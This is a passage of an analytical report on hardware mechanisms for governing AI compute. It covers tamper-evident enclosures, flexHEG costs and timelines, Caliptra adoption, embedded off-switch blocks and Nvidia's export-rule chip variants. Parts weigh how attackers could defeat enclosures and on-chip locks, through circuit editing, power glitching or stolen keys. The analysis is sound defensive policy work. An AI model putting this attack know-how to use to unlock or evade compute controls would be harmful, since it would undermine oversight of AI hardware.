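The wall of an enclosure can contain a fine wire mesh. Drilling through the wall changes the mesh's electrical properties, which sensors can detect. The enclosure can also derive a secret key from those properties, so that damaging the wall destroys the key. A GPU that had lost its key could no longer sign valid reports. This method needs no battery, but deriving the key can take seconds, so catching a fast attack might also require active sensors.

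Companies have used such enclosures for decades to protect small security processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, only four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the main US standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

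AI accelerators are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for a B200. If the enclosure wall sits between the chip and its cooler, the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside, air or liquid has to pass through the wall without giving an attacker a way in. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal foam that blocks any straight path. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

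Larger enclosures are easier to design because they don't have to fit around a particular chip, but someone has to open them more often. From Meta's published record of training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues calculate about one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. Dividing by the number of GPUs gives the average time between failures in an enclosure:

| GPUs in the enclosure | Average time between failures |
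|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 years |
| 8 | 260 days |
| 72 | 29 days |
| 576 | 3.6 days |

Many failures need only a restart, so technicians would open the enclosures less often than this. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding spare GPUs so that a sealed unit can keep working after some have failed. If one failure in ten permanently disabled a GPU, a 72-GPU rack would lose about five in four years, and five spares would increase its GPU count by about 7 percent. Spares work better in an NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where a failed chip leaves a hole in a grid.

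For anything as large as a rack, doors and supervised repairs seem more practical than a permanent seal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) outlines a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks, with maintenance doors and bent channels for cables, air and water. The parts for the enclosure, sensors and other defenses would cost an estimated 1 percent or less of the price of the cluster. At 72 GPUs per rack and $30,000 per GPU, 1 percent of the price of the eight racks' GPUs alone would be about $170,000. The estimate comes from a three-week study and leaves out the cost of the guards and inspectors that the plan also needs.

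Inspectors wouldn't have to check every enclosure. If an owner has tampered with a share p of them and inspectors check n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the owner has tampered with 1 percent of the units, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one tampered unit. This assumes that inspectors always recognize tampering, which is doubtful if a state did it.

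In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya treats seals and enclosures as only one layer of defense and expects cameras, sensors or guards to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Aarne goes further in the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposing to secure the entire data center with tamper-evident cameras, controlled access and attestation from the equipment inside. This approach avoids the cooling problem and makes repairs easier, but the owner has to let outsiders monitor the building.

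### The effort and money required

Petrie and Aarne divide the development work into four projects and estimate the labor for each.

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Workload records | About 24 |
| Automated checks | 4–14 or more |
| Total | About 42–92 or more |

The processor estimate includes 2 to 4 person-years to study existing network cards and 10 to 40 to design a new processor block. Its range is wide partly because engineers might be able to reuse open-source security processors.

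The workload records would list each calculation and data transfer so that the guarantee processor could check them against the rules. Most of the labor, about 20 person-years, would go to the workload-description language and its checks, and the rest to tools that translate existing GPU programs. If each accelerator adds 10 kilobytes of data a second, 100,000 of them produce a gigabyte a second, which is too much for every guarantee processor to store in full for long, so the processors would have to share the analysis.

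Work on the automated checks includes 4 person-years for basic rules, such as limits on operations, and at least 10 for harder questions, such as whether a company is using reinforcement learning.

Petrie and Aarne expect the whole effort to cost $10 million to $100 million. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, labor would cost about $13 million to $28 million, so a $100 million budget would leave at least about $72 million for manufacturing, security tests and delays. If the system were installed on a million GPUs, that budget would come to $100 per GPU.

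They expect deployment within two to four years if the parts are easy to integrate with current hardware. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until chip designers included the functions in new accelerators. Ease of integration is the main uncertainty, and adding engineers may not resolve it, because the project also needs cooperation from Nvidia or the data-center operators.

The cost of each unit may matter more than the development budget. For a $30,000 H100, Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept an added cost of $300 to $600 in typical cases (1 to 2 percent), $1,500 under regulation (5 percent) and $6,000 with high-level backing (20 percent). Cankaya sets a similar target of less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent. A new network card, a share of an enclosure and a few spare GPUs could easily exceed the lower limits, so developers would probably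 not accept a full flexHEG retrofit without at least a legal requirement.

### What engineers have built so far

Parts of flexHEG exist as prototypes, but nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated the complete system on a data-center GPU. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. The AI processor made up most of that cost, so the added parts cost less than $2,500. The prototype was not intended to meet all of the design's security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but they don't report how accurately it identifies workloads.

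Work on enclosures is at a similar stage. TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware and was hiring engineers to design and prototype them, according to a job advertisement by jonathan h. The advertisement gives no results from independent attacks on the enclosures or from long-term use in a data center. Such tests matter because an attacker with enough time to image or modify a chip can extract its secrets, as a talk description from the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) points out.

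The most complete test under way is at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to retrofit two eight-H100 servers. An FPGA-based DC-SCM will start before the host, check the firmware and sign power readings. A programmable network card will monitor and limit traffic. Another machine will compare this evidence with a signed description of the job the operator claims to be running.

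The institute will run its own attacks on the system, and Lucid won't see the test plan in advance. The two have agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power readings to within 10 percent. That would be accurate enough to notice a large secret training run, but an operator could still hide a small one within the margin of error.

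This project should provide much better evidence than the designs alone, because the servers will be running real workloads while a separate team tries to cheat. But Lucid Computing acknowledges that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and verifying their installation. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. That date looks out of reach, with only prototypes and a 16-GPU test to show at the end of 2026.

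## Security blocks designed into new chips

A mechanism inside the die is harder to unplug or fool than a part added to a server, but the chipmaker has to include it before the factory makes the chip. Designers already assemble much of a modern chip from blocks, which are ready-made circuit designs that they buy, share or reuse, and a governance mechanism could be another block.

Chipmakers want Caliptra, an open root-of-trust block started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but four years after its announcement, no company seems to have confirmed an AI accelerator that contains it. No manufacturer backs the embedded off-switch, a 2025 proposal to fill a chip with thousands of small locks. It would take up little silicon but require a lot of work from chip designers.

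### Caliptra's path to market

Data-center chips have usually relied on separate components for security, according to Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024). Shah (2022) reported in *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra* that Caliptra's founders announced it as a free, open alternative inside the chip. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* describes Caliptra as a reusable block for CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators.

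When the chip powers on, Caliptra starts alongside the chip's own boot processor. It derives the chip's identity, and the boot processor sends it measurements of the firmware. Caliptra can then sign an attestation report. The keys stay in a hardware vault, so firmware can request a signature but never read the key, according to a 2023 presentation at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference.

Caliptra is useful for governance because outsiders can inspect the design of the circuit that signs the reports, which they can't do with Nvidia's own root of trust. Caliptra doesn't count operations, check licenses or measure distance.

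| Date | Step | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Founders announce Caliptra and publish an early design | 0 |
| December 2022 | Project joins the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group | 2 |
| August–September 2023 | Outside security review of version 0.9 | 10–11 |
| February 2024 | Version 1.0 | 16 |
| September 2024 | Version 1.1 | 23 |
| April 2025 | Version 2.0 | 30 |
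| October 2025 | Version 2.1 | 36 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Planned volume production of a BMC chip that uses Caliptra | 39–41 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Planned samples of an SSD controller that complies with version 2.0 | 48–50 |

RISC-V International's *CHIPS Alliance Welcomes the Caliptra Open Source Root of Trust Project* (2022) gives the date Caliptra joined the alliance. Microsoft hired NCC Group, the security company that published *Public Report* (2023), to do the review. The dates for versions 1.0 to 2.0 come from the roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), which planned version 2.1 for September 2025. The CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 in mid-October, about a month late.

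Version 1.0 handled identity, measurement and attestation, but the chip still needed its own root of trust for other jobs. Version 2.0 added quantum-resistant signatures, a controller for the chip's fuses, and a second processor that runs the chipmaker's own firmware. That processor would be a natural place for license-checking code, but chipmakers had to wait two and a half years for the complete package.

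### The chips that contain it

The products confirmed to use Caliptra are supporting chips. In a press release carried by TechPowerUp, ScaleFlux calls its FC5116 the first SSD controller to integrate Caliptra. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server control chips. ASPEED (2026), the largest maker of BMC chips, says its AST2700 and three other chips use Caliptra 2.x.

The AST2700 could put Caliptra into many servers. ASPEED unveiled it in mid-2024 and planned volume production for early 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and Washinmura's *ASPEED* (2026) reports that the company expects shipments to grow rapidly in 2027. ASPEED showed the chip almost a year before the release of Caliptra 2.0, so its engineers presumably worked from a draft or changed the chip later. StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2026* (2026) says that key customers will get samples of ScaleFlux's newer FC6116,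 which followed the released design, in the fourth quarter of 2026, about a year and a half after version 2.0 came out.

It is harder to confirm whether the founders' own chips contain Caliptra. In its specification, the CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept", meaning a planned inclusion, for Google's and Microsoft's cloud chips and AMD's server chips. AMD's new server CPU, Venice, has an improved root of trust with quantum-resistant algorithms, according to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, and Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* lists a silicon root of trust in AMD's latest accelerator. Either could be Caliptra, but neither article names it. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, says that Microsoft put a new security chip in every new Azure server in 2025, but that was the Azure Integrated HSM, a different product.

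Some adoption of Caliptra may not be public, because chipmakers don't always name the security blocks they use. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* says that cloud companies are increasingly embedding Caliptra. But the public evidence is still far short of the headline of SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, which said the block was going into all data-center chips, including every one from the four founders.

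Google's OpenTitan, also an open root of trust but a separate chip, took longer still. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) says the company had worked on the design with others for six years before manufacturing started. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) followed 13 months later. The first chips went into Chromebooks, and in *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks*, lowRISC expected them to reach Google's data centers later in 2026. Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits, so part of its design built on existing work.

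### Caliptra's size and who controls the design

Kelly puts the full Caliptra 2.1 design at 1,640,145 logic gates, the basic units of digital circuits. The engine for quantum-resistant cryptography accounts for 521,368 of them. At four transistors per gate, the logic takes about 6.6 million transistors. Caliptra also needs 585 kilobytes of fast memory, which adds about 29 million transistors at the usual six per bit.

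The total of roughly 35 million transistors is about 0.04 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The CHIPS Alliance says the block has no measurable effect on efficiency because it runs only during start-up and updates.

Caliptra took years because competing companies had to agree on a common design and then test it, not because of its size. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) describes checks by the founders' engineers and by outside firms that use mathematical methods to prove properties of the circuit. The project publishes its test results with each release. In August 2026 the CHIPS Alliance (2026) was still describing new tests for version 2.2, developed by lowRISC, Google, Microsoft and others.

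Anyone can contribute, and Antmicro's *Caliptra* lists AMI, ASPEED, Axiado, Marvell, Nuvoton and ScaleFlux among the companies involved. But the four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. A government that wanted a governance function in the standard version would have to persuade three of them. It could also extend the open design on its own, but would then need a chipmaker willing to use the result.

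### The embedded off-switch

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes security blocks that stop a chip from working without current authorization. Petrie's earlier firmware design would put a similar check on chips people already own, but an attacker who defeats the one processor making that check has unlocked the chip. The new design repeats the check thousands of times across the die:

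1. When the chip powers on, each block's usage allowance is zero, and the block holds up the part of the chip it controls.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
3. The authorizer signs a license for each nonce and sends the licenses back.
4. Each block checks its license against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
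5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. If it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip again.

The chip stops working when it stops receiving new licenses, so nobody has to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded building. Copying an old license doesn't help, because it matches only the nonce the authorizer signed.

Each block controls logic that the chip can't do without. In Petrie's simplest example, the block is a switch that sends data left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. Without a license, the data goes nowhere. Other blocks could add numbers. An attacker can't just cut out the block, because the chip would also lose the routing or addition that the block performs.

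### Why thousands of locks are harder to break

Petrie wants to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. If the project spent its whole budget on 10,000 chips, that would be $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of an H100.

A laboratory could edit a circuit with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, but most of these tools cannot resolve the features on the most advanced chips. Petrie also places the security transistors right beside the working ones, so an editing mistake is likely to damage the chip.

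Suppose a laboratory edits each block successfully 99.9 percent of the time, and a failed edit ruins the chip. The chance of getting through n blocks is

P = 0.999^n

For 10,000 blocks, P is about 0.005 percent, or one chip in 22,000. At an assumed ten minutes per edit, one machine would need 69 days to edit a single chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips in a year would therefore take about 1,900 machines, even if every edit succeeded.

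An attacker might settle for part of the chip, since GPUs can run with some cores switched off. If a tenth of the cores depended on only 1,000 blocks, the same laboratory would succeed 37 percent of the time. A tenth of an H100 is hardly worth the effort, but designers should still put many of the blocks on paths that every core shares.

Glitching is a different threat because one disturbance of the power supply can affect the whole chip at once. Petrie proposes randomizing when each block does its critical checks, so that a single glitch can't disrupt them all, and adding detectors that reset the allowance.

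Copies of a block share the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a logical error in the signature check can open all of them. A stolen authorization key also opens every block. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on one chip, including some that rely on shared secrets instead of public-key signatures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the blocks are also vulnerable because they lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie lists a secure enclosure as an optional extra defense.

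Having many blocks also makes licensing more work. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs with 10,000 blocks each needs a billion signatures per renewal, or about 11,600 a second if licenses are renewed daily. The whole fleet also needs new licenses after a power cut. Each nonce has 128 bits, so every GPU sends out 160 kilobytes per renewal. (Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks.) The operator of an isolated data center might object to exporting that much random-looking data, because stolen information could be hidden in it.

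### How much of the chip the blocks would fill

Petrie bases the area estimate on a published circuit for checking signatures that has fewer than 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, plus the random number generator and control logic, a block has about 40,000 transistors. Then

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

and 400 million / 80 billion = 0.5 percent of an H100.

AMD's MI455X, a newer and larger accelerator, has 320 billion transistors, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026), so the same 10,000 blocks would make up only about 0.13 percent of its transistors. But a larger chip has more data paths to guard, and if the number of blocks grew in proportion to the transistor count, the share would stay at 0.5 percent.

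The estimate seems to depend heavily on keeping the signature circuit tiny. Caliptra's engine for the same type of cryptography has 270,156 gates, 30 times as many as the circuit Petrie cites. Ten thousand copies of it would take up about 13.5 percent of an H100's transistors. But Caliptra's engine also signs with secret keys and has to keep them from leaking. An off-switch block only checks signatures, so a much smaller circuit is plausible.

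The alternatives are less certain to fit. Petrie wants some blocks to resist quantum computers, and 1,000 copies of Caliptra's engine for that would add about 2.6 percent to an H100. A circuit that only checks signatures should be smaller. For blocks that use AES, a standard encryption method with shared secret keys, Petrie cites a circuit of 20 square micrometers on an old 40-nanometer process. That figure must be a mistake, because a circuit that size would have room for only a few dozen gates, and Caliptra's AES engine has 61,019.

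### Why transistor share is not the whole cost

Every block needs wires to carry nonces out and licenses in, and a place in the layout where the surrounding circuitry leaves room. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate this physical design work, even though they take up little area.

Timing is probably the most expensive risk. All the signals in a stage of the chip have to arrive within one tick of its clock, so if a security block adds delay to the slowest path, the whole clock has to slow down. Losing 1 percent of a $30,000 chip's speed costs $300, far more than the silicon for the block. Petrie would put the blocks on paths with time to spare, which should mostly avoid the slowdown, but engineers have to check every location.

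The blocks also complicate factory testing. A factory switches each chip on and off many times before selling it, and the blocks start with no allowance every time. The factory therefore needs either a supply of licenses or a test mode that bypasses the blocks. A test mode would be faster, but attackers would look for it.

Key provisioning, or getting the right keys into each chip, depends on the type of block. In Petrie's main design, the public key is part of the circuit, so every chip is manufactured with it and there is no secret to protect. With shared secrets, the factory has to program each block separately. At 256 bits per key, 10,000 blocks need 320 kilobytes of secrets per chip, or 320 gigabytes for a million chips. Anyone who stole the database of these secrets could forge licenses for all the chips. The Caliptra project is working on a related problem, how to send keys safely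 from one root of trust to the other blocks on a chip.

TSMC doesn't publish its prices, so a cost estimate has to start from round assumptions:

- A wafer, the disc of silicon on which the factory makes the chips, costs $20,000 and yields 40 working dies the size of an H100's. Each die then costs $500 before memory and packaging.
- A full set of masks, the plates that print the circuits, costs $30 million.
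- The additional design and verification take 100 person-years at $300,000 each.
- The manufacturer sells a million chips at $30,000 each.

| Item | Type of cost | Calculation | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Per unit | 0.5% of $500 | $2.50 |
| Dies lost to defects in the blocks | Per unit | 0.4% of $500 | $2 |
| Electricity over four years | Per unit | Up to 3.5 watts at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour | Up to $12 |
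| Design and verification | One-time | $30 million / 1 million | $30 |
| New masks | One-time | $30 million / 1 million | $0 or $30 |
| Computing circuits displaced | Per unit | 0.5% of $30,000 | $0 or $150 |

The defect figure assumes that there are 0.1 defects per square centimeter and that any defect in a block ruins the die. The electricity figure assumes that the blocks draw power in proportion to their area in a 700-watt chip. They would probably draw less, since the signature circuits are idle between licenses.

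Every new chip needs new masks anyway, so they are an extra expense only if the manufacturer adds the blocks to a chip it has already finished designing. The last row applies if the die is already as large as the factory's machines can print, because the blocks then replace circuits that would have done useful work. The biggest accelerators are close to that limit.

The total is roughly $50 to $230 per chip, or 0.2 to 0.8 percent of the price, which is below the 1 to 2 percent that Petrie and Aarne think developers would typically tolerate. The total depends little on the wafer price and more on sales volume. Doubling the wafer price would add less than $5, but if the manufacturer sold only 100,000 chips, the two one-time costs would each rise to $300 per chip and the upper total to about $770, or 2.6 percent. These figures exclude the costs of a slower clock, the factory's extra testing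 time and the licensing service.

On the same assumptions, Caliptra's silicon costs about 20 cents per chip.

### From specification to volume production

Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia doesn't publicize its engineering schedules, but that according to some sources, major changes to a chip's architecture take about three years from design to rollout. The table shows one plausible way to divide those three years into stages. The stage lengths are assumptions, and in practice the stages overlap.

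| Stage | Months | What happens | Adding a governance block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 6 | Architects decide what the chip will do and how much area each part gets | Easy |
| Logic design and verification | 12 | Engineers describe the circuits in code and test them in simulation | Possible, but harder toward the end |
| Physical design | 6 | Engineers place the transistors, route the wires and check the timing | Disruptive, because neighboring circuits have to move |
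| Masks and first chips | 4 | The factory makes the masks and processes the first wafers | Requires a return to physical design and new masks |
| Testing and start of production | 8 | Engineers test the chips, fix faults and prepare for volume | Same |

The last practical time to add a security block to a new chip is the end of logic design, about 18 months before production. Engineers can still make small repairs later by changing a few of the masks for the wiring, but they can't add 400 million transistors that way.

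Chip designers need to know about some security blocks earlier than others. Caliptra is a single unit that connects to the rest of the chip at a few defined points, so a team can leave space for it and insert the finished version fairly late. Off-switch blocks sit inside the data paths of many units, and each unit's designers have to plan for them, so the decision to include them belongs in the specification.

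If a government orders the blocks when the first chips come back from the factory, in month 28, and the blocks are ready, the manufacturer could repeat physical design and every later step. Production of the revised chip would then start in month 46, ten months after the original. The manufacturer would have to pay for new masks and divert engineers from its next product, so it would more likely put the blocks in its next generation of chips. At Nvidia's recent pace, that would mean a delay of about two years.

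Production also starts gradually. AMD (2026) announced in May that it had begun increasing production of Venice. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* gives the fourth quarter as the target for the 256-core model and 2027 for the full range.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, not counting the time new chips need to replace older ones. One year looks too short, because even after the logic is finished, the remaining stages take about 18 months, and several companies would have to be at the right point in their schedules. Ansari cites a more plausible estimate of 18 months to 4 years for leading chip firms to develop such mechanisms.

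Caliptra's record points to the upper half of that range or beyond. Its founders had commercial reasons to adopt it, and it doesn't restrict their customers, whereas an off-switch would start with less support and more unsolved engineering. Ansari puts on-chip metering, which includes Petrie's blocks, among the mechanisms that still need research and have no working prototype. A legal mandate could speed up the decision to include the blocks but would do little to shorten verification or manufacturing.

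### Better access, but permanent mistakes

A security block on the die can sit directly in the path of a chip's work, including work that stays inside a rack, which a network card would miss. Petrie suggests that later versions could allow only approved model weights, or keep a signed record of the computations each block has let through. Such a record would give a regulator much better evidence than Caliptra, which can identify the firmware but not the workload.

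Ansari describes a cheaper form of integration. The H100 already has counters that record operations, memory accesses and traffic, and a manufacturer could adapt them for governance. But engineers built them to find faults, and firmware can access them, so they offer the weakest protection against cheating. Ansari would use the counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and an enclosed guarantee processor where the stakes are higher. This plan is sensible for the next few years, since nobody can buy a chip with Petrie's blocks.

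All the integrated options depend on the chipmaker, which could refuse to build the blocks, delay them, or build them badly. Buyers also have to trust that the chipmaker hasn't hidden a way to bypass the blocks, or to shut down or spy on a customer's chips.

Open designs make security blocks easier to audit, and Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the governance functions in dedicated blocks that outsiders can audit without seeing the rest of the chip. For the off-switch, though, auditors would also need to see the surrounding layout to confirm that no useful path bypasses the blocks, and Nvidia would be least willing to show them that part of the design. As with the guarantee processor, auditors would also have to compare some finished chips with the approved design. A change to the masks would appear in every chip the factory made from them, so a small sample could reveal the change if the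 auditors recognized it.

In 2026, the Caliptra project disclosed a flaw in its version 2.1 code, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-11835*, and published a fix. But no update can repair the circuits of a finished chip. A fault in an off-switch block could stop a paying customer's GPU, and the only remedy might be to replace it.

The built-in keys also can't be replaced after the chips are made. If someone steals the authorizer's private key, the thief can license every chip that trusts it. If the authorizer loses the key and all its backups, a million chips worth $30 billion stop working permanently. Petrie proposes guarding backups, using different keys for different batches, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a license. Replaceable keys would make it easier to recover from theft or loss, but an attacker could try to replace them too.

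## Chips modified to meet export rules

Since 2022, Nvidia has repeatedly modified finished accelerators within months so that it could keep selling to Chinese customers under new US rules. Fortune (2023) described the first change as "a clever tweak" followed by a new label. These changes took far less time than the roughly three years estimated for building a security block into a new chip because each time Nvidia started from a design it already had and reduced part of it.

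### From rule to product

| Product | Notice or rule | First public evidence | Production or delivery | Time from notice or rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | August 26, 2022 | November 2022 | In production in the third quarter of 2022 | At most 5 or 9 weeks |
| H800 | August 26, 2022 | March 2023 | In use by March 2023 | At most 7 months |
| RTX 4090 D | October 17, 2023 | December 2023 | On sale in January 2024 | About 3 months |
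| H20 | October 17, 2023 | November 9, 2023 | On the market in early 2024 | 3 to 7 months |
| B30A | April 9, 2025 | 2025 | None known by December 2026 | 20 months and counting |

None of these is a confirmed date of first volume shipment, so the intervals are only approximate.

The A800's interval depends on which date it is counted from. On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Nvidia's filing, quoted by Converge Digest, put the threshold for other chips at roughly the level of the A100. Nvidia therefore knew this threshold six weeks before the first parts of the public rule took effect on October 7, a date given in a BIS (2022) briefing.

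Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter, according to *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* in Tom's Hardware. If Nvidia meant the calendar quarter, production started within five weeks of the notice and before the public rule existed. If it meant its fiscal quarter, which ended on October 30, production could have started up to nine weeks after the notice. By November, the Chinese server makers Inspur and H3C were offering machines with the new chip, according to the Reuters report *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*.

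The H800, a modified H100, became public in March 2023, seven months after Nvidia received notice of the export rules. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. The modification itself probably took less than seven months, because the H100 was still new when the notice arrived and Nvidia had to finish it first.

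Nvidia's response to the October 2023 rule looks even faster. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on November 9, 23 days after the rule came out, that Nvidia had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips and would start mass production within a month. Nvidia may have worked extremely fast, but it seems more likely that it started before the rule came out. The government had already widened its license requirements in July 2023, so Nvidia knew that the rules were tightening, even if it didn't know the new thresholds.

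The H20 then took longer to reach customers than the samples suggested. Tom's Hardware reported its arrival in China in early 2024, after rumors of a 2023 launch, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* described pre-orders at around the same time. Nvidia said in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in May 2025, that the H20 had been on the market for over a year, so sales had begun by May 2024.

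In September 2022, AMD said it could no longer sell its MI250 accelerator to China but believed it could still sell the previous-generation MI100. It later made the MI308, a cut-down accelerator for China, but there is too little public information to date the steps from rule to shipment.

### What Nvidia reduced

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that had both high computing power and fast links to other chips. A chip that fell below either limit could be exported without a license. For computing power, the rule multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score was

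624 × 8 = 4,992

The export rules set limits of 4,800 for computing power and 600 gigabytes a second for link speed. The A100's link speed was exactly 600. Nvidia left the computing power unchanged and cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, equal to eight of the A100's 12 links at 50 gigabytes a second each.

Nvidia also slowed the H800's links. Reuters' source said their speed was cut by about half, which would leave 450 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the server version of the H100. Tom's Hardware reports 300 gigabytes a second, which is half the speed of the H100 sold as a plug-in card. Nvidia would not say what else it had changed.

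Slower links mainly hurt large training runs. Even so, Chinese companies had ordered more than 100,000 A800s by August 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics.

The October 2023 rule closed this route by dropping the link-speed test, so any chip that scored at least 4,800 now required a license. The rule also covered some lower-scoring chips with a high performance density, which is the score divided by the die area in square millimeters. For example, it covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

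Wccftech gives the H20 a maximum of 296 trillion operations a second. At 8 bits, its score is

296 × 8 = 2,368

which is 1.3 percent below 2,400. Its die is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9, again just below the limit. An H100 scores nearly 16,000.

The density test, which divides a chip's performance score by its die area, may have made a modified old chip more attractive than a new one. A large die with most of its computing power disabled passes because the unused area still counts toward the total. A new die with the H20's score and the H100's density would measure only about 120 square millimeters and would fail.

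The H20 has 78 active streaming multiprocessors, compared with 132 in a server H100. That difference alone would leave the H20 with 59 percent of the H100's computing power, but it has only 15 percent, so Nvidia must also have slowed the arithmetic in each multiprocessor. Nvidia increased the memory from 80 to 96 gigabytes, which is consistent with a package that has six memory stacks instead of five.

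Language models spend much of their time reading weights from memory when they generate text, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Patel and colleagues calculated that the H20 was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models, a commercially important task, despite having about a seventh of the computing power. Nvidia had optimized features that the rule didn't restrict, including memory speed.

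The October 2023 rule covered Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, whose score was about 5,285. Nvidia sold a version in China, the RTX 4090 D, with 114 active multiprocessors instead of 128, which lowered the score to about 4,700.

Transformer describes the B30A as a rumored product with about half the performance of a B300, and no other change is on record. The B300 joins two dies in one package, so a single-die version would fit that description. Nvidia could then reuse the die and change only the package.

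### How one design becomes several products

Chipmakers sort and limit finished dies even when no export rule requires it, because large dies rarely come out perfect. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the rate assumed for the off-switch estimate, an H100 die has 0.81 defects on average. The share with none is

e^(−0.81) = 44 percent

Throwing away the other 56 percent of dies would be very expensive. Nvidia therefore designed the die with 144 multiprocessors but sells the server H100 with only 132 switched on. A die with a few broken multiprocessors can still be sold as an H100, and one with more can be sold as a cheaper product.

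The usual process has four steps:

1. The factory tests each die and records which units work and how fast they run.
2. The manufacturer assigns the die to a product according to the results and the orders it has to fill.
3. Equipment burns fuses on the die that switch off broken or surplus units and links, and record which product the chip is.
4. The manufacturer packages the die with memory and installs firmware that sets its speed and power limits.

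A new export version changes the instructions for steps 2 to 4. Engineers have to write a new test program, adapt the firmware and check that the reduced chip works in servers. They don't have to design circuits, make masks or wait for new wafers. Making masks and first chips takes about four months on the schedule assumed for a new security block. Nine weeks would not have been enough for even that stage, which is strong evidence that the A800 used the A100's die.

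Limits set by burning fuses can last because burned fuses are permanent. Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the export limit. That suggests a fuse or a missing connection, though Nvidia didn't explain the method in that statement.

### The cost when the rule changes again

A chip that barely meets a rule loses its market if the government tightens the rule slightly. When the October 2023 rule covered the A800 and H800, Nvidia could still try to sell them in other regions because they were almost as good as the originals. The H20 was harder to sell elsewhere.

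On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. On April 14 it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. There was no grace period for selling existing stock. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold inventory and purchase commitments, equal to about 10 percent of that quarter's revenue. The charge was lower than the $5.5 billion Nvidia first expected because the company was able to reuse some materials.

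Nvidia also could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in sales in the next. AMD warned that the same policy could lead to charges of up to $800 million on the MI308 and related products.

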